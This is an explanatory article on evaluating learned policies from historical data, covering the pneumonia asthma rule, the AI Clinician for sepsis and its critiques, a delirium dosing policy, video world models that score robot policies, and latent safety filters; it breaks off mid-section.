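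## What happened when hospital records were used to judge new treatments?

Hospital records have produced very favourable estimates for new treatment rules, but some of these estimates depended on a handful of patients. In an older case, an accurate prediction from the records would have been dangerous to act on, but researchers noticed this before they put the most accurate model to use.

### The asthma rule

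In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Given one patient who died and one who survived, a network trained on one of the datasets assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86 percent of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature, did so 77 percent of the time.

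Another program learned rules that people could read. One rule linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the records correctly. Doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of asthmatic patients die when treated in intensive care and 25 percent would die if sent home. A hospital decides to send home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8 percent. The model correctly predicts 5 percent for asthmatic patients, so the hospital sends them home, and 25 percent of them die.

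The model had learned $V^b(\text{asthma})$, the outcome if the old doctors make every decision. The hospital needed $Q(\text{asthma}, \text{home})$, the outcome if doctors treat an asthmatic patient at home, but the records contain hardly any such cases. Testing the model on other patients from the same records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same doctors treated them too. A corrected model that predicted 25 percent would do worse on that test. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the uncorrected model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know what will happen under existing care, which is what the model predicts.

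The team kept the neural networks out of the planned clinical trial and went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its asthma weight was a single number that anyone could see and change. The team could have fixed the networks too, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but rejected the networks because it couldn't tell what else they had learned. The team caught the error before the networks were used, and there is no recorded harm.

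The 1990s network probably made other errors too. Caruana and colleagues later used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to train a model that gives each feature its own curve, which people can inspect and redraw. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, and they suspect that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. A conference abstract published by AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the 1990s network had probably also linked chest pain and heart disease to lower risk. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

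The data on one blood test similarly reflected the old doctors' decisions. The newer model predicted a lower risk for patients who hadn't had the test, which suggests that doctors didn't order it for people who looked healthy. If a hospital began testing everyone, that clue would disappear.

### The AI Clinician

Whereas the pneumonia model only predicted an outcome, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to choose treatments. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain.

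| Part of the problem | What the AI Clinician used |
|---|---|
| Development data | 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one Boston hospital |
| Test data | 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals across the United States |
| States | 750 groups of similar patients, based on 48 variables, plus death and discharge |
| Actions | 25 combinations of five fluid doses and five vasopressor doses, chosen every four hours |
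| Reward | 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died |
| Discount | 0.99 per step |

Survival meant being alive after 90 days in the Boston data and leaving hospital alive in the test data. Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each action led from one state to another, then solved the resulting model for the best policy. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could choose only treatments that doctors had given fairly often.

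They built 500 such models from different selections and groupings of the patients. They scored each one using self-normalised importance sampling on Boston patients held back from training, and picked the one with the best lower confidence bound. The best of 500 scores is likely to be partly luck, so testing the chosen model at other hospitals was sensible. There, the doctors' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's 84.5. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the doctors.

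A formula from Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, helps to interpret these numbers. If a fraction $m$ of patients die and the average stay lasts $T$ steps, then

$$V \approx 100\,\gamma^{T}(1 - 2m).$$

Their own sepsis patients stayed for 13 steps on average. With that average and a discount of 0.99, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of 17.6 percent, close to the 16.4 percent who actually died in hospital. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 corresponds to 1.9 percent. If these values were right, better doses of two kinds of treatment would prevent nine in ten deaths. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) is also optimistic about such systems, but it cites a possible improvement in the death rate from about 13 percent to about 5 percent.

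The AI Clinician's results are a retrospective finding. Komorowski and colleagues said that it would need testing in clinical trials with real-time data.

### An estimate based on 25 patients

Gottesman and colleagues wrote their critique before the AI Clinician paper came out, and three of them also worked on the AI Clinician. They criticised the general method and illustrated its problems by training a similar policy on sepsis patients from the same Boston database.

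The test set had 3,855 patients. On average, doctors had treated only 25 of them as the learned policy recommended at every step, and all the others got a weight of zero. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, at 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

Komorowski and colleagues tried to avoid this by making their policy slightly random for the evaluation. It took the recommended action 99 percent of the time and split the remaining 1 percent among the other 24. Every patient then has some weight, but one departure from the AI's advice divides the weight by about

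$$\frac{0.99}{0.01/24} = 2{,}376,$$

if the doctors were equally likely to choose either action. A patient whose doctor departed from the advice once therefore counts for very little beside one whose doctor never did.

Gottesman and colleagues got implausibly high values from a learned model. With their discount of 0.95, a value of about 50 already meant that nobody died. The model's estimates for the learned policy reached 70, which would require zero deaths and much shorter stays. The learned policy appeared better than the doctors' under a doubly robust estimator, which combines the model with importance weights, but the advantage disappeared when they used the weights alone.

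The learned policy also depended heavily on how they grouped patients into states, so the same records could produce quite different advice for the same patient. They divided the patients into 100 groups, then repeated this with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 percent.

The range of permitted actions also affected what the algorithm recommended. When it could decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it recommended this noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could recommend. The overuse disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

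### Do patients do best when doctors agree with the AI?

Komorowski and colleagues also supported their policy with mortality data from the test hospitals. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI Clinician's advice, and it rose the further doses were above or below that advice.

Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve for their own learned policy, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so high doses are associated with more deaths whatever a policy recommends. The different policies produced similar curves because four of the five dose levels were close to zero compared with the largest doses, so most recommendations looked like almost no treatment on the graph.

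The curve is weak evidence for the AI Clinician's advice because useless policies can produce it too, but this doesn't mean the advice was bad.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) challenged the AI Clinician. They complained that many researchers had been able to work with relatively little oversight because medical machine learning is complex and its datasets are large. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied with more details of their work and maintained that the system could make useful recommendations.

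### How leaving patients untreated can score well

Some of the policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained recommended minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. If 60 percent die, and the reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death with no discount, the expected value of treatment is −20. The records contain no comparable untreated patients, so the value of no treatment is a guess. If that guess is 0, the algorithm selects no treatment.

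Komorowski and colleagues' rule against rare treatments helps with this, because a policy can't choose treatments doctors almost never gave. But not treating patients can also score well because of how the policy is evaluated, rather than how it is trained.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, and 5 percent of them die whether or not they are treated. The other 200 are severely ill, and 40 percent of them die even with treatment. Doctors treat all of the severely ill and a random half of the mildly ill. In total 120 patients die, so the doctors' policy is worth 76.

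Now someone uses the same records to judge a policy of never treating anybody. Importance sampling keeps only the 400 untreated patients, who were all mildly ill. Twenty of them died, so the self-normalised estimate is 90. If 80 percent of the severely ill would die without treatment, the policy's true value is 60.

This happened in Gottesman and colleagues' data, where never treating anyone seemed to beat every other policy, including the doctors'. In the example, the average weight of 0.8, instead of 1, would be a warning sign, and the missing fifth are the severely ill patients.

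### Counting hazardous choices

Several of the AI Clinician's developers later helped to examine its safety. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous choices. They then compared how often doctors had made them with how often the AI Clinician would have done so for the same patients:

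| Hazardous choice | Decisions where it could arise | How often doctors made it | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment for low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% | Less often |
| Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% | Less often |
| No fluids despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 53.8% | No significant difference |
| Maximum fluid dose despite signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% | Less often |

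Out of 984,269 decisions, doctors made 21,489 hazardous ones (2.2 percent) and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079 (2.0 percent), nearly 7 percent fewer. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which reduced the number to 18,929.

This comparison doesn't require predicting how patients would have responded, so it avoids the hardest part of off-policy evaluation. It is reasonable evidence that the AI Clinician would make these particular mistakes slightly less often in the situations that doctors faced. But those situations resulted from the doctors' treatment. For example, the fourth hazard applies only to patients who have accumulated more than ten litres of fluid. A policy that gave less fluid from the start would probably bring fewer patients to that point, but it might leave more of them with low blood pressure. The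 count can't show which effect would be larger.

Some doctors also had good reasons for choices that the study labelled hazardous. Festor and colleagues note that doctors may deliberately raise the blood pressure of patients with a certain kind of brain haemorrhage. They also acknowledge that some patients near the end of life remained in the data, despite efforts to exclude them. If doctors left those patients' low blood pressure untreated, this would have increased the doctors' count of hazardous choices and distorted what the AI learned.

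This kind of confounding can be strong. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues trained another system for sepsis that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given them to these patients only about 40 percent of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the doctors were wrong, because families often decide to stop extraordinary measures and the training data didn't record those decisions.

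The two groups' systems also differed on how to treat the sickest patients. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues described tended to withhold treatment from them. Both groups trained their systems on hospital records, so records alone aren't enough to resolve this difference.

### What does 99.5 against 0 mean?

Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy:

| Policy | Median estimated value | Middle half of the estimates |
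|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0 | −1.5 to 0.6 |
| Original AI Clinician | 99.5 | 99.5 to 99.5 |
| Retrained with penalties | 90 | 89.2 to 90 |

The gap of 99.5 points between the doctors and the AI Clinician can't be an estimate of lives saved, because the doctors' value of 0 doesn't match how their patients fared. By the formula above, a value of 0 means that half of the patients die. The AI Clinician's 99.5 means that at most one in 400 does, and discounting would lower that figure further. But Festor and colleagues selected their patients from the Boston database in the same way as the original study, in which 18.9 percent died within 90 days.

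The gap shows that this method, applied to these records, ranks the AI Clinician far above the doctors. The hazard counts from the same study make such a large improvement harder to believe, since the AI Clinician's count and the doctors' differed by only about 1,400 decisions in nearly a million. Both results could be right, because doses can matter in many situations that the four hazards leave out, but then the value estimate is the only evidence for a large benefit.

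The narrow range around 99.5 adds little support. Festor and colleagues obtained it by recalculating the value on 2,000 random resamples of the data. If patients who survived carry nearly all the weight, nearly every resample will give a value close to 100, whether or not those patients resemble the other patients.

The same problem affects the claim that the retrained system became safer without getting much worse. Its value fell from 99.5 to 90, but Festor and colleagues point out that the added penalties would lower the value anyway, so the drop doesn't show how patients would fare. Both the values and the hazard counts are retrospective findings. The researchers did not compare outcomes after safe and hazardous choices because off-policy evaluation is difficult, and they describe the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was never meant for use as it stood.

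### Three patients out of 2,531

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, published their effective sample sizes. They trained a policy to set the dose of a sedative every six hours, with the aim of preventing delirium in intensive care. The training data came from a hospital in Seoul, and a hospital in Salzburg supplied a second test. A stay without delirium earned a reward of 1, and delirium cost 1. They used conservative Q-learning, the method that lowers the values of unusual actions, and evaluated the result in two ways:

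| Hospital | Method | Doctors' policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Fitted Q evaluation | −0.051 | 0.390 |
| Seoul | Importance sampling | 0.283 | −0.475 |
| Salzburg | Fitted Q evaluation | −0.436 | 0.186 |
| Salzburg | Importance sampling | −0.251 | 0.923 |

The two methods disagree about which policy is better in Seoul. Lee and colleagues had made the new policy slightly random, so that it took its preferred action 99 percent of the time, as with the AI Clinician. Even so, the effective sample size for importance sampling was only 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions in Seoul and 8.00 out of 274 in Salzburg. The 95 percent interval for the new policy in Seoul ran from −3.2 to 1.2, although a stay's return cannot exceed 1.

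Fitted Q evaluation favours the new policy at both hospitals and has much narrower intervals than importance sampling, but it was less accurate on the doctors' policy, whose results are known. In Seoul, 1,721 admissions passed without delirium and 810 did not. Counting these as 1 and −1 gives an average of 0.36 before discounting, and the same calculation for Salzburg gives −0.23. Importance sampling came fairly close to both numbers, while fitted Q evaluation was too low by about 0.4 in Seoul and 0.2 in Salzburg. Errors of that size are equal to a large part of the advantage it gives the new policy, which is 0.44 in Seoul and 0.62 in Salzburg.

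Lee and colleagues' finding is also retrospective, and they say the effective samples are too small to evaluate their policy with reasonable certainty. They plan to compare the policy's advice with doctors' decisions on new patients before considering a small trial.

### Tests with doctors and patients

The AI Clinician generally advised giving less fluid and more vasopressors, and randomised trials provide some evidence about this approach. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) review several of these trials in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. In one, patients who got less fluid and earlier vasopressors died about as often as patients who got more fluid. In another, restricting fluids for patients with septic shock didn't reduce mortality either.

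These results make a ninefold reduction in deaths look even less likely, but they don't test the AI Clinician. The trials applied one strategy to a whole group, while the AI Clinician adjusts doses to each patient. A more recent trial gave extra fluid only to patients whose bodies responded to it. They needed organ support for less time, which suggests that tailoring treatment can help, but doctors in that trial followed a stated protocol instead of a policy learned from records. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most of the evidence for using reinforcement learning and similar methods to personalise fluids is still retrospective.

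In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied the separate question of how doctors would use AI advice. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a display of AI recommendations. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and a third were unsafe. The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The share of unsafe recommendations they caught rises to 92 percent if it includes cases in which they would have asked a senior colleague.

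This is a favourable result for human oversight, and no patient was at risk. But the unsafe recommendations involved extreme doses, and Festor, Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made doctors look better at stopping them than they are. A policy that is wrong because it had too little data to learn from may recommend doses that look ordinary.

The doctor and the system together form a third policy. If doctors reject nearly a third of the safe advice and most of the unsafe advice, a value estimated for the AI alone doesn't apply to the treatment patients receive. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines other ways advice may affect decisions.

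AI has had more success in hospitals at detecting sepsis. Nguyen and colleagues describe five emergency departments where the share of patients who received the full set of recommended care rose from 68.4 to 78.3 percent after the departments introduced automated monitoring, specialist nurses and remote consultations. Such systems mostly help doctors start a familiar treatment sooner, so nobody has to estimate the value of an untried dosing rule.

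An alert system for acute kidney injury performed well on retrospective data but made outcomes worse in real use, according to Festor, Nagendran and colleagues. Festor and colleagues had earlier described the same trial more cautiously, as showing possible harm in some contexts. This is the only one of these cases with recorded harm to patients. The system issued warnings and didn't choose doses, so the harm may have had a different cause from the errors in the sepsis and delirium estimates.

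## Can a video world model predict how well a new robot policy will do?

A video world model can often predict which of several similar robot policies will do best. Its predicted success rates are less reliable and can be far too high for a policy that moves differently from those in the training data.

Testing a robot is slow, though usually less risky than testing a medical treatment. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the OpenVLA policy in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. Researchers would therefore like to run most trials inside a model that generates video.

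### Running a policy inside generated video

The policies in question take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and output movements of a robot arm. A trial inside the model goes as follows:

1. The policy receives an image of the starting scene and the instruction.
2. It chooses its next movement, or a short series of movements.
3. The world model generates the video frames that should follow.
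4. The policy looks at the generated frames and chooses again, and this repeats until the time is up.
5. A person, or a vision-language model that can answer questions about images, watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

The share of successful trials is the policy's predicted success rate. It also estimates the policy's value if the only reward is 1 at the end of a successful trial.

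Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) argue in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that a single model could in principle judge any policy on any task, because there is only one physical world. As with the road model, though, its predictions are guesses for movements missing from its training data.

### A familiar policy and its noisy versions

Quevedo and colleagues trained a world model on recordings of several kinds of robots and on data from LIBERO, a software simulator. Some of the LIBERO data came from OpenVLA, so the model's training data already included that policy's behavior. They then ran OpenVLA in both the world model and LIBERO. GPT-4o judged the generated videos. They also tested versions of OpenVLA with random noise added to its movements, which ruined its performance. The true success rates come from the simulator, not from a physical robot. The figures below are from the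 paper's three-author version; later papers cite it as *WorldGym*, with six authors.

| Policy | Tasks | True success rate | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| With noise of 0.1 | All | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With noise of 0.2 | All | 0.06 | 0.28 |
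| With noise of 0.5 | All | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model underestimated OpenVLA's success rate on every group of tasks and overestimated that of every noisy version. Errors by GPT-4o, which judged the videos, probably explain little of this. On recorded LIBERO videos with known outcomes, GPT-4o recognised 95 percent of the successes and rarely mistook a failure for a success. Missing 5 percent of successes would lower a success rate of 0.91 to 0.86, not to 0.69. But generated videos may be harder to judge than recorded ones.

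The low scores may come from faults in the video. Quevedo and colleagues show an orange disappearing while the robot is handling it, which would make the task impossible to finish. The high scores suggest that the model is more likely to generate a false success when the movements are unlike those in its training data.

The model ranked the three noisy versions correctly, but this is weak evidence because the true rates of 0.09 and 0.06 differ by less than their standard errors. The comparison with the original policy is more worrying. If the four groups of tasks count equally, OpenVLA averages 0.67 in LIBERO but 0.42 in the world model. The world model scores the least noisy version higher, at 0.50, although its true rate is 0.09. The predicted 0.50 has a standard error of 0.15, so the reversal could be chance, but the model still fails to show the original's true lead of 0.58.

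### Why the direction of the error matters

An engineer who trusts a score that is too low may discard a good policy or run unnecessary trials. If the score is too high, the engineer may let a robot work around people and breakable things even though it fails nine times in ten.

Pessimistic methods deliberately lower the scores of unfamiliar policies. Here the familiar policy scored too low and the unfamiliar ones too high. An engineer who approved every policy with a predicted success rate of at least 0.45 would reject OpenVLA and approve the third-noisiest of its competitors, a version that succeeds 9 percent of the time. Correcting every score by OpenVLA's average error would make this worse. OpenVLA's scores are 0.24 too low on average, and adding 0.24 to the noisy version's score would raise it to 0.74. Searching for the policy with the highest score would add the further problem of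 model exploitation.

Random noise is an artificial test, though. A newly trained policy's mistakes are more systematic, and these figures don't measure how much a world model would overestimate its performance.

### Eight versions of one policy on a real robot

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (December 2025), reports more encouraging results. The team took Veo 2, a general video generator, and trained it further on robot recordings. They used it to evaluate eight checkpoints, or saved versions, of a policy for a two-armed robot. In each trial, a checkpoint acted on generated frames for eight seconds, and people judged the result. The team compared these results with over 1,600 trials on real robots.

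Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction in familiar conditions, the model ranked the eight checkpoints accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but rose roughly linearly with them.

The team then used an image editor to change the starting scenes and rebuilt the edited scenes in the real world. For the best checkpoint, the model correctly predicted that extra soft toys on the table would matter least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, and the predictions were again too low. The videos also helped explain failures, such as when the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar object, a banana.

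These results are compatible with those of Quevedo and colleagues because the two studies tested different kinds of unfamiliarity. Choromanski and colleagues mainly changed the *scene*, whereas the noise in the LIBERO experiment changed the *actions*. The checkpoints Choromanski and colleagues tested belong to one family and learned from demonstrations on one type of robot, so their movements were probably much like those in the video model's data, even when they reached for the wrong object. The studies also differ in model size, trial length and judge, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Good rankings within one family are little evidence that a video model can predict how well a policy will do if it has a different design or has learned to move in a new way.

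Choromanski and colleagues also searched for dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both behaviours with real props. Such a search doesn't require accurate success rates, because a careful real test can check each predicted danger. But it can miss dangers that the model fails to predict.

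### Invented successes

Most robot datasets consist of human demonstrations, in which the robot nearly always grasps the object. A model trained on them therefore gets thousands of examples of successful grasps but few of misses. If a new policy closes the gripper two centimetres to the left of a cup, the model may show the cup being lifted anyway. The policy then receives images of a cup in its grip and continues the task, so one false grasp can turn a failed trial into a success. The faulty road model made a similar mistake when it let cars recover from the edge too often.

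*PlayWorld* tested whether different training data would help. A vision-language model suggests tasks involving the objects on a table, and a robot policy attempts them. The system rewords the instructions to vary the robot's behavior, which also produces missed grasps, slips and collisions. It can run for up to eight hours without supervision.

The researchers compared models trained on six hours of this robot play, six hours of human demonstrations, and six hours in which people moved the robot freely. The table gives the visual difference between generated and real video, so lower is better:

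| What happens in the video | Demonstrations | Human play | Robot play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| Object slides | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 |
| Object slips | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 |

The three models perform almost equally well on successful attempts, so a test on successes alone would have missed the advantage of training on robot play. The most common error of the model trained on demonstrations was predicting success for attempts that failed.

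The researchers also compared predicted and real success rates for 18 policies, using 50 generated trials and 20 real ones for each. The model trained on robot play gave a correlation of 0.88. Even a perfect model would probably have given a correlation below 1, because a success rate measured over 20 trials has a standard error of about 0.11 for a policy that succeeds half the time.

Human play data produced the worst predictions of policy success, often with blurry video, although it did slightly better than demonstrations on every kind of failure in the table. The researchers suggest that varied data can hurt predictions if it doesn't resemble what the target policies do.

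### Learning about failures without recording them

Two other 2026 projects avoid collecting new robot data. They alter recorded movements, for example by shifting where the gripper ends up, and have the world model generate video of the result. No real footage of the altered movements exists, so other models score the generated videos, and reinforcement learning trains the world model to produce videos that score higher.

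In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their scoring model on human labels of visible defects, such as an object that rises after a missed grasp. They then tested their world model on 160 altered movement sequences. Reviewers found faulty interactions between robot and object in 48 percent of its videos before this extra training and 6 percent afterwards.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two scores for its model, HF-WM. One measures physical plausibility, and the other measures whether the robot follows the given movements. With only the plausibility score, the model tended to generate nearly motionless scenes, or plausible motion that contradicted the commands. With only the movement score, the robot moved correctly but the objects behaved less plausibly.

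A plausible video may also fail to match what will happen. If a gripper catches the rim of a cup, the cup may stay in its grip or slip, and a video of either would look plausible. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when part of the scene is hidden, their scoring model may reward a video that looks right but is physically wrong.

They tested DreamTrue on 240 trials by four policies in a simulator called RoboTwin, and compared it with an earlier world model, Ctrl-World:

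| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes predicted as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Average error, counting direction | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Average error, ignoring direction | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Correlation with true success rates | 0.86 | 0.96 |

DreamTrue got 23 of the 240 trials wrong. It predicted success in 12 trials that failed and failure in 11 that succeeded. These errors nearly cancel, so its average error was only +0.4 points. The third and fourth rows compare success rates in groups of ten trials, where the typical error was still 7 points. DreamTrue's training data included other episodes from RoboTwin, which may have helped. Because the comparison is between two different models, we also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the altered movements.

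Tu and colleagues compared HF-WM's predictions with real robot results for six policies, using 90 real sessions for each. GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.98.

In both of these tests, the world model received movements that the policy had already made in the simulator or on the real robot. The policy didn't react to generated frames, so errors in the video couldn't affect its movements. The model may also have been able to infer the outcome from the movements, since a robot that has missed an object often reaches for it again. Each policy also had to be run first, so these tests measure the model's accuracy without showing that it can forecast how an untried policy will do. The *PlayWorld* and Veo experiments were closer to a real forecast, because their policies acted on generated frames.

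### Good-looking video can mislead

Researchers often compare world models by the quality of their video. Ma and colleagues checked which measures of video quality correlate with correct predictions about policies. They took 324,000 short generated segments from entries to a public competition, chained them into trials of 20 to 30 segments, and had people rate each trial from 0 to 3, where a score of 2 or higher means that the video reached the same outcome as the real robot.

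| Measure of the video | Correlation with the human rating |
|---|---|
| Objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspective looks right | 0.86 |
| Robot follows the instruction | 0.84 |
| Interactions look physical, according to a vision-language model | −0.11 |
| Surface textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| Background stays the same | −0.45 |

The last two measures fail because a completely still video scores well on them even though it ignores everything the policy does. A model that ignored the policy's movements would give every policy the same score, so how the model receives those movements matters a lot. In one comparison, a common way of feeding them in raised the accuracy of the robot's path only from 0.158 to 0.162, while drawing them as an image aligned with the video raised it to 0.353.

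Ma and colleagues also trained a vision-language model to replace the human raters. Its rating matched the human rating for 88 percent of videos and was within one level for 99 percent, which Ma and colleagues call near-perfect agreement. But the 99 percent includes some errors about whether the video got the outcome right, which matters most, because ratings of 1 and 2 differ on that and are only one level apart.

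The same caution applies to their advice on training data. When they added general videos of physical events to their own robot recordings, the average of seven quality measures rose from 0.565 to 0.614, and they concluded that such videos offer the best overall balance. But the gain comes from the measure of how stable surface textures are, which they had found to be misleading. Without that measure, the average falls slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612. Tu and colleagues found that adding 83,000 recordings of human hands made generated video much more like real video, but this doesn't show that the model scored policies more accurately either. The *PlayWorld* comparison is more useful for choosing data because it used policies' real success rates.

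### When is a ranking enough?

A high correlation means that predicted and real success rates lie close to a rising straight line, but it can be any rising line. Suppose a model predicts

$$\hat p = 0.5 + 0.5\,p$$

for a policy with true success rate $p$. Policies that succeed 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time get scores of 95, 75 and 55 percent. The correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is perfect, yet the model predicts that a policy that nearly always fails will succeed more often than not.

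Correlation also depends on how much the tested policies' true success rates vary. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 and are unrelated to the true rates, the correlation is about 0.95 when the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.30, but about 0.45 when theirs is 0.05. The same model can therefore show a high correlation on a mix of good and bad policies but be little help in choosing between good ones.

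Both Choromanski and colleagues and Tu and colleagues also report a measure of ranking errors, the *mean maximum rank violation*:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |p_i - p_j| \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For each policy, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the largest true performance gap between it and any policy the model misranks it against, then averages these gaps over all the policies. MMRV was 0.002 for HF-WM's six policies and 0.06 for the scene changes in the Veo study. For OpenVLA and its three noisy versions, it is 0.29, because the model ranks two of the four policies in the wrong order even though their true performance differs by 0.58. For the noisy versions alone, it is 0. MMRV doesn't measure whether the model's scores are too high or too low.

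A good ranking is enough to decide which of ten checkpoints to try first on a real robot, provided the real trials still take place. It is also enough to decide which scene changes need more training data.

Deciding whether a robot may work unsupervised requires knowing its actual success rate. Failing once in 20 attempts and failing once in 100 differ by only 4 percentage points, less than DreamTrue's typical error. Real trials of a few policies can show how to convert a model's scores into real rates, but the conversion may fail for a policy that behaves differently, just as adding 0.24 failed for noisy OpenVLA.

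To decide whether a new policy should replace one already in use, we can compare its predicted success rate with the old policy's known real rate, but the prediction must then be accurate. If we score both policies in the world model instead, it only has to rank them correctly. However, the old policy has often supplied much of the training data, and the LIBERO results suggest that the model may then underrate the old policy and overrate the new one. As in the driving example, a filter that blocks individual movements needs even more accurate predictions.

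## Can a robot rely on safety values learned inside a world model?

A robot can rely on safety values learned inside a world model to prevent many failures, but far from all. A filter that checks single movements inside the world model may miss a danger absent from the model's data, and a more cautious filter often stops the robot from finishing its task.

### What a latent safety filter does

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, proposed the *latent safety filter*. One of their tasks was to pick up an open bag of sweets with a robot arm without spilling any. Equations for sweets sliding in a soft bag are hard to write, so they trained a world model on 1,300 recorded attempts, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were clean lifts and 150 were spills. The model compresses each camera image into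 a set of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A classifier gives each latent state a margin $\ell$, which is negative if a failure is visible, such as sweets on the table.

The filter also needs a *safety value* $V$, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it, and a *fallback policy* that makes this effort. The researchers trained both on rollouts inside the world model, so they didn't have to spill any more sweets. When the robot is working, each step goes as follows:

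1. The task policy, which can be a program or a person with a remote control, proposes a movement.
2. The world model predicts the latent state that would follow.
3. If the safety value there is above a threshold, the robot makes the movement.
4. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses a different one.

### The worst moment instead of the sum

The ordinary Bellman equation adds up rewards. The *safety Bellman equation* keeps the lowest margin:

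$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. Suppose a car's distance from a ditch is 2 metres, then 0.5, then −0.1 (inside the ditch), then 1.5. The sum is 3.9, which looks fine, but the safety value of the first state is −0.1 if the car could have done no better. Later success can't make up for a failure.

A negative safety value means that the robot will fail whatever it does. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, the arm knocked over two blocks. The classifier registered a failure at step 28, after the blocks had fallen, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

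For training, they use a discounted version, which averages over next states if these are random:

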